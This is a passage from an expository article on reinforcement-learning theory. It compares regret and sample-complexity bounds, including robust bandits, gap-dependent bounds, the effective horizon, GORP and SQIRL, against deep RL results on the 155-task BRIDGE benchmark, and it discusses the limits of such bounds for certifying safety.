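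The true environment only has to stay within the limits that one of the learner's hypotheses sets, so it no longer has to be on the list itself. Regret is measured against the best reward that this hypothesis guarantees in the worst case. If a correct hypothesis guarantees only that some action's average reward is at least 0.7, the bound guarantees that the learner's average reward approaches at least 0.7, even if the action's true average is 0.8. If several hypotheses are correct, the one with the highest guarantee counts. The weakness is that a correct hypothesis may set such loose limits that it guarantees almost no reward.

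The learner's predictions come from a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis bets against the market's current forecast and gains wealth if the hypothesis is correct and the forecast violates it. An additional pessimistic bettor profits when the forecast reward is higher than the actual reward. The forecast is set so that total wealth stays constant, so no bettor can keep winning and the errors must stay small. For a finite list of N hypotheses, the total squared error is at most ln(2N/δ) with probability 1−δ, or about 21 for a million hypotheses and δ = 0.001.

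The learner turns forecasts into decisions using a version of the DEC adapted to sets of distributions. The resulting upper and lower bounds on regret do not match, but they are close enough to determine which problems allow regret to grow no faster than T raised to some power less than 1, provided that the forecasting errors also grow slowly enough.

Appel and Kosoy work out two cases. In robust linear bandits, a point in a space of dimension Z specifies each hypothesis through W linear constraints on the outcome probabilities. Regret is of order

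Z(1/sine + 1)R√(WT),

apart from logarithms, which improves an earlier Z² to Z. The numbers of actions and outcomes do not appear, but R, a measure of how well-conditioned the problem is, and "sine" may depend on them. Sine reflects the angle at which the constraints meet the boundary of the possible distributions. With Z = W = 10, R = 1 and a sine of 0.1, the explicit constants in the theorems make the bound informative after about 10¹² steps. With a sine of 0.001, it takes more than 8,000 times as long.

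The second case is a table whose transition rows are sets of distributions. When the total expected reward in an episode is limited to about 1, the regret bound over T episodes is of order √(H²S³AT), so it again depends on the number of states S, and with a higher power than in ordinary tabular learning. For a million states, ten actions and H = 100, the bound is vacuous until about 10²³ episodes.

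The best earlier bound grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T. Adjusted for the different reward scale, it is of order H(SAT²)^(1/3) and becomes informative after 10¹³ episodes. The new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, or 10⁴³ episodes. Its algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret that grows like √T.

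## Comparing bounds with deep reinforcement learning in 155 environments

The dimension of a hypothesis class can be far smaller than the number of states, but a bound based on it still has to hold for the hardest environment in the class. An instance-dependent bound uses properties of one environment, so it can be much lower for an easy environment than for a hard one of the same size. Researchers can also test such bounds by checking whether learning is slower in environments where the bound is higher.

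### Gaps between actions

One such property is an action's gap, the expected return lost by taking the action once and acting optimally afterwards. In the eleven-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, the gaps for moving back range from 0.04 to 0.19. It takes on the order of (log T)/g² tries to distinguish an action with gap g from the best one. Each try loses g in expected return, so the action adds about (log T)/g to the regret, which then grows like log T instead of √T.

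Many earlier bounds of this kind applied only after a number of episodes that could be exponentially large. In *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019) proved one that holds for any number of steps. In many settings, its largest term is a logarithm times the sum of 1/g over all suboptimal actions in all states. They also showed that no algorithm can improve on this sum in general.

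Two other terms can be larger. One grows as the smallest gap shrinks, even if that gap belongs to an action that hardly matters, and Simchowitz and Jamieson prove that existing optimistic algorithms cannot avoid a similar term. The other is of order S²A times a power of H and barely depends on the gaps. It is the same kind of S² term that delayed UCBVI's guarantee. Suppose an environment has a million states and ten actions, and every wrong action has a gap of 0.1. The sum of 1/g is then 90 million, while S²A is 10¹³. Ignoring constants and powers of H, the S²A term is about 100,000 times as large as the 1/g term.

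### A first comparison in small environments

In *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, Conserva and Rauber (2022) tested how well such quantities track measured regret. Their software package, Colosseum, computes the diameter, the sum of 1/g, and the "environmental value norm", which is the largest standard deviation of the next state's value. They varied the size and randomness of a simple grid world and compared each measure with the regret of a near-optimal algorithm tuned to each version.

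None of the three measures followed the regret throughout. As Conserva and Rauber raised the probability that a random action replaces the agent's choice, the diameter grew much faster than the regret, while the value norm fell. The random actions make a particular state harder to reach, but they also make the agent's choices matter less. When the grid was enlarged, the diameter and the sum of 1/g grew roughly in proportion to the number of states, while the regret grew faster. Conserva and Rauber also point out that the sum of 1/g rises when all gaps shrink, although finding a nearly optimal policy becomes easier because every action is nearly optimal.

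They then ran five tabular algorithms with guarantees on a benchmark of twenty environments for each of four settings. In one of these settings, UCRL2's regret was higher in environments where the diameter and the value norm were higher. Another algorithm, PSRL, did poorly in many environments without episodes because its planning often hit the ten-minute time limit.

### Building the tables

These environments had fewer than a thousand states. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) made the comparison on popular benchmarks for deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks choose the actions. Their BRIDGE dataset contains 155 deterministic tasks: 67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen (a set of generated game levels) and 33 from MiniGrid (a collection of grid worlds). The tasks have 3 to 18 actions, and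 from tens to tens of millions of states.

Calculating an instance-dependent bound usually requires the complete table of transitions and rewards, and for many of these games even the number of states was unknown. Laidlaw and colleagues wrote a program that starts from the initial state, tries every action in every state it finds, and queues each new state. It then merges states that show the same screen, give the same rewards and lead to the same next states. An Atari state takes 10 to 12 kilobytes, so 100 million of them would fill more than a terabyte without compression. To keep the tables manageable, the researchers limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps. Most Atari actions last half a second, so the 30 steps of the task Pong-30 cover the first 15 seconds of Pong.

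They trained two standard algorithms on each task for up to five million steps. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts a policy directly, while DQN (deep Q-network) learns a value for each action. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117.

### Learning from random play

Suppose an agent rates each action by the average return from taking it once and then moving at random until the episode ends. Surprisingly, the tables show that always choosing the highest-rated action is optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks. These include 80 of the 95 tasks that PPO solved, but only 24 of the other 60.

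The corridor has this property too. With twenty steps per run, a robot that moves at random after its first step reaches the dock 4.6 per cent of the time if that step is forward and 3.1 per cent if it is back. Random play rarely reaches the dock, but its success rates still show that forward is the better first move.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this observation into an algorithm called GORP ("greedy over random policy"), which chooses the actions of an episode one at a time.

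1. It lists every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence, it plays m episodes. Each consists of the actions chosen so far, then the sequence, then random actions until the end.
3. It averages the rewards that follow the actions already chosen, and finds the sequence with the highest average.
4. It keeps the first action of that sequence and moves on to the next step of the episode.

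With k = 1, GORP follows the random policy's values directly. A larger k lets it look ahead before random play begins, which helps in tasks where those values are misleading. Choosing H actions this way takes H²Aᵏm steps of experience.

The effective horizon, E, is the smallest value of k + log_A m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. GORP then needs H²A^E steps, whereas the worst case over all deterministic tasks is about HA^H/2. In the corridor, 1,350 random runs per action are enough to identify the better first move with about 98 per cent probability, and later moves are easier. The effective horizon is therefore at most 1 + log₂ 1,350, or 11.4, instead of 20.

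The effective horizon, E, depends on how rewards are arranged. If only one sequence of actions earns anything, random play almost never finds it, so E is about H. If every correct action earns a reward, E hardly grows with the length of the episode. Delaying all those rewards until the end makes no difference, because GORP always plays to the end of the episode.

The exponential growth in E is unavoidable in general. For any algorithm and any value of E up to H, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task with an effective horizon of at most E that takes the algorithm on the order of H²A^E/E steps. The task resembles a series of combination locks, each with E dials and a reward for opening it.

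### How well the bounds predicted PPO

The researchers compared five formulas with the number of steps PPO needed:

- The worst-case bound uses only A and H.
- The covering length L is the number of random episodes needed for an even chance of trying every action in every state. The bound is HL.
- The planning window W is how many steps ahead an agent has to look if it ignores all later rewards. The bound is H²A^W.
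- The state-counting bound is SAH, within which a deterministic version of R-MAX finds an optimal policy. The paper calls it SAT because it writes T for the length of an episode.
- The effective-horizon bound is H²A^E, with an upper bound on E calculated from the table.

In the results below, a rank correlation of 1 means the formula puts the tasks in the same order of difficulty as PPO's results, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. For half of the tasks, the formula is too high or too low by no more than the median factor. Both figures cover only tasks that PPO solved. The last column gives the share of all 155 tasks that the best cut-off correctly classifies as solved or unsolved by PPO.

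| Predictor | Rank correlation | Median factor of error | Successes and failures predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 63% |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 6 × 10⁶ | 72% |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 10⁵ | 75% |
| State count (SAT) | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |
| Steps DQN needed | 0.77 | 2.3 | 85% |

Of the five formulas, the state count comes closest to the number of steps PPO needed, but it ranks the tasks almost as badly as the worst-case bound. Coming this close is weak evidence for the formula, because PPO collected at least 1,024 steps before its first update and stopped at five million. A constant guess of 70,000 would be within a factor of about 70 for every task PPO learned to solve, without indicating which tasks are harder. Similarly, predicting that PPO always succeeds would be right for 61 per cent of the tasks, only slightly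 less often than predictions based on the state count.

Two of the tasks show how little the number of states can matter. A level of the game Jumper has 120,000 states, which gives a state-counting bound of about 22 million steps. But its effective horizon is 1, so GORP has at least an even chance of solving it in 3,600 steps, using one random run per action. A level of Fruitbot has only 379 states and a state-counting bound of about 136,000 steps, but the calculated bound on its effective horizon is 24.1. Random play gives little guidance there, and an algorithm that explores at random gains little from the small number of states.

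PPO and DQN each solved the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway in under 1.5 million training steps. The worst-case bound for this task is about 10²⁵ training steps. The bound based on the planning window is 2 × 10²⁴, and the one based on the covering length is 3 × 10²³. The effective horizon is at most 8.1, which gives a bound of 18 million, while the state count gives 5 million.

The evidence on changes to a task is more mixed. Laidlaw and colleagues added potential-based shaping to the MiniGrid rewards, producing 77 new versions, and compared the predicted change in learning time with the measured one. For PPO, the effective horizon's predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the measured changes, against 0.20 for the planning window's. For DQN, the planning window did better, at 0.70 against 0.35. The other three bounds do not depend on rewards, so they predict no change. Because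 shaping usually made little difference to PPO, their median error for PPO was a factor of 1.3, against 2.4 for the effective horizon.

### What the effective horizon leaves out

The effective horizon treats every step of an episode as a separate problem, so it cannot account for generalisation. In Pong-30, PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000 steps, while GORP needed over 80 million. The paper gives a bound of roughly 5 billion steps, although the effective horizon of 14.9 in its list of tasks would give about 3.5 × 10¹⁴. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the neural networks learn to hit the ball once and reuse the skill in later rallies, whereas GORP has to learn each hit separately.

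The calculation also needs the full table, which a program builds by trying every action in every state. Ordinary planning can then find the best policy directly from the table, so computing the effective horizon this way takes more experience than solving the task. Building and analysing a table took up to five days, while a typical full training run took two to eight hours.

A general formula can avoid the table, but its bound may be far too loose. In the smallest empty MiniGrid room, random play reaches the goal with probability at least about 0.00137 after any action that leaves the goal reachable. A theorem that uses only this probability gives an effective horizon of at most 8.5. The calculation from the table gives less than 1.64, which lowers the bound on the number of steps by a factor of about 1,900. Bounds based on the smallest gap are also often loose, because they count tiny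 gaps in states that GORP almost never reaches.

The researchers could not build tables for full-length Atari games of up to 27,000 steps, so they compared the algorithms directly in seven games. GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two games and only one of them in another three. This suggests that random play remains informative over long episodes, but the comparison does not test the size of any bound.

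Language models would also need a different starting point, because random tokens rarely form a useful answer. The definition allows a pre-trained policy to replace random play, but the number of actions is still a problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of twenty tokens, GORP needs 40 million tokens even when k and m are both 1, and each extra step of lookahead multiplies that by 100,000.

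### Adding randomness

GORP compares actions by returning to exactly the same state, which is often impossible if transitions are random. A fixed list of actions is also a poor plan when the agent cannot know where it will end up. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces GORP's averages with regression, which predicts returns for states the agent has not seen. The resulting algorithm, SQIRL ("shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning"), builds a policy one step of the episode at a time.

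1. It plays m episodes, using the policies already learned for earlier steps and random actions from the current step onwards.
2. It fits a function that predicts the return of random play from the state and action k − 1 steps ahead.
3. It works back to the current step. At each stage, it fits a new function to the immediate reward plus the best predicted value of the next state.
4. It fixes the policy for the current step, which is to take the action with the highest prediction, and moves on.

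The stochastic effective horizon is k + log_A(1/Δ²), where Δ is the smallest gap in any state between the best and second-best action, measured by the values that k − 1 steps of lookahead produce. The bound again depends on the number of states, S, because the regression has to learn values for many states. When the values are stored in a table, the sample complexity is of order kH³SA^(E+1)/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million states, ten actions, H = 100, k = 1, Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this is 10¹⁷ steps, compared with 10¹¹ from the best bounds for algorithms that explore deliberately. SQIRL has the advantage of also having guarantees for neural networks, in which a measure of the complexity of the functions they can represent replaces S.

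To test SQIRL, Laidlaw and colleagues added "sticky actions" to the 155 tasks, so the environment repeats the previous action with 25 per cent probability at each step. PPO solved 96 of these versions, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85 per cent of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed. The rank correlation between the numbers of steps needed was 0.83 for SQIRL and PPO and 0.48 for PPO and DQN.

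This is good evidence that random exploration followed by a little lookahead captures much of what makes these tasks easy or hard for PPO. But the experiment compares algorithms with each other, so it does not show whether the new bound is close to the measured number of steps. The researchers tuned k and m separately for each task. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding deep reinforcement learning rather than a practical replacement for it.

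### Predicting speed and certifying safety

A rank correlation of 0.81 is useful for deciding which tasks to try first, because a wrong prediction wastes some computing time and such errors matter less over many tasks. But a safety claim is usually about one system in one environment, and a good average fit doesn't rule out that this case is an exception.

A developer could not rule out an agent learning a dangerous skill in 100 million steps just because the effective-horizon bound is 5 billion. The same reasoning would have failed for Pong-30, where PPO needed less than a ten-thousandth of that number. The developer would need a lower bound for the specific algorithm and environment. The lower bound above does not help, because it shows only that some task with the same effective horizon is hard.

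The opposite claim, that an agent will have learned the right behaviour after a given number of steps, does require an upper bound. But the effective-horizon bound applies to GORP. Laidlaw and colleagues prove related bounds for two algorithms that are closer to PPO and DQN, but not for PPO and DQN themselves. In 24 tasks, PPO failed to find an optimal policy within five million steps even though choosing actions by the random policy's values would have been optimal. When the researchers used the effective-horizon bound to predict whether PPO would succeed, the best cut-off was wrong in about 22 of the 155 tasks, and they chose that cut-off using the same tasks.

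The effective horizon requires only a 50 per cent chance of success, which is far too low for a guarantee. In deterministic tasks, this is easy to fix by running GORP ten times and keeping the policy with the highest return, which reduces the chance of failure to less than 0.1 per cent.

Unfamiliar environments are a harder problem. Even if a formula had held for PPO in all 155 tasks, and these were a random sample of the environments where people will use PPO, the data would be compatible at the 95 per cent level with the formula failing in up to 1.9 per cent of those environments. The tasks are not a random sample, since the researchers had to choose deterministic games short enough to enumerate.
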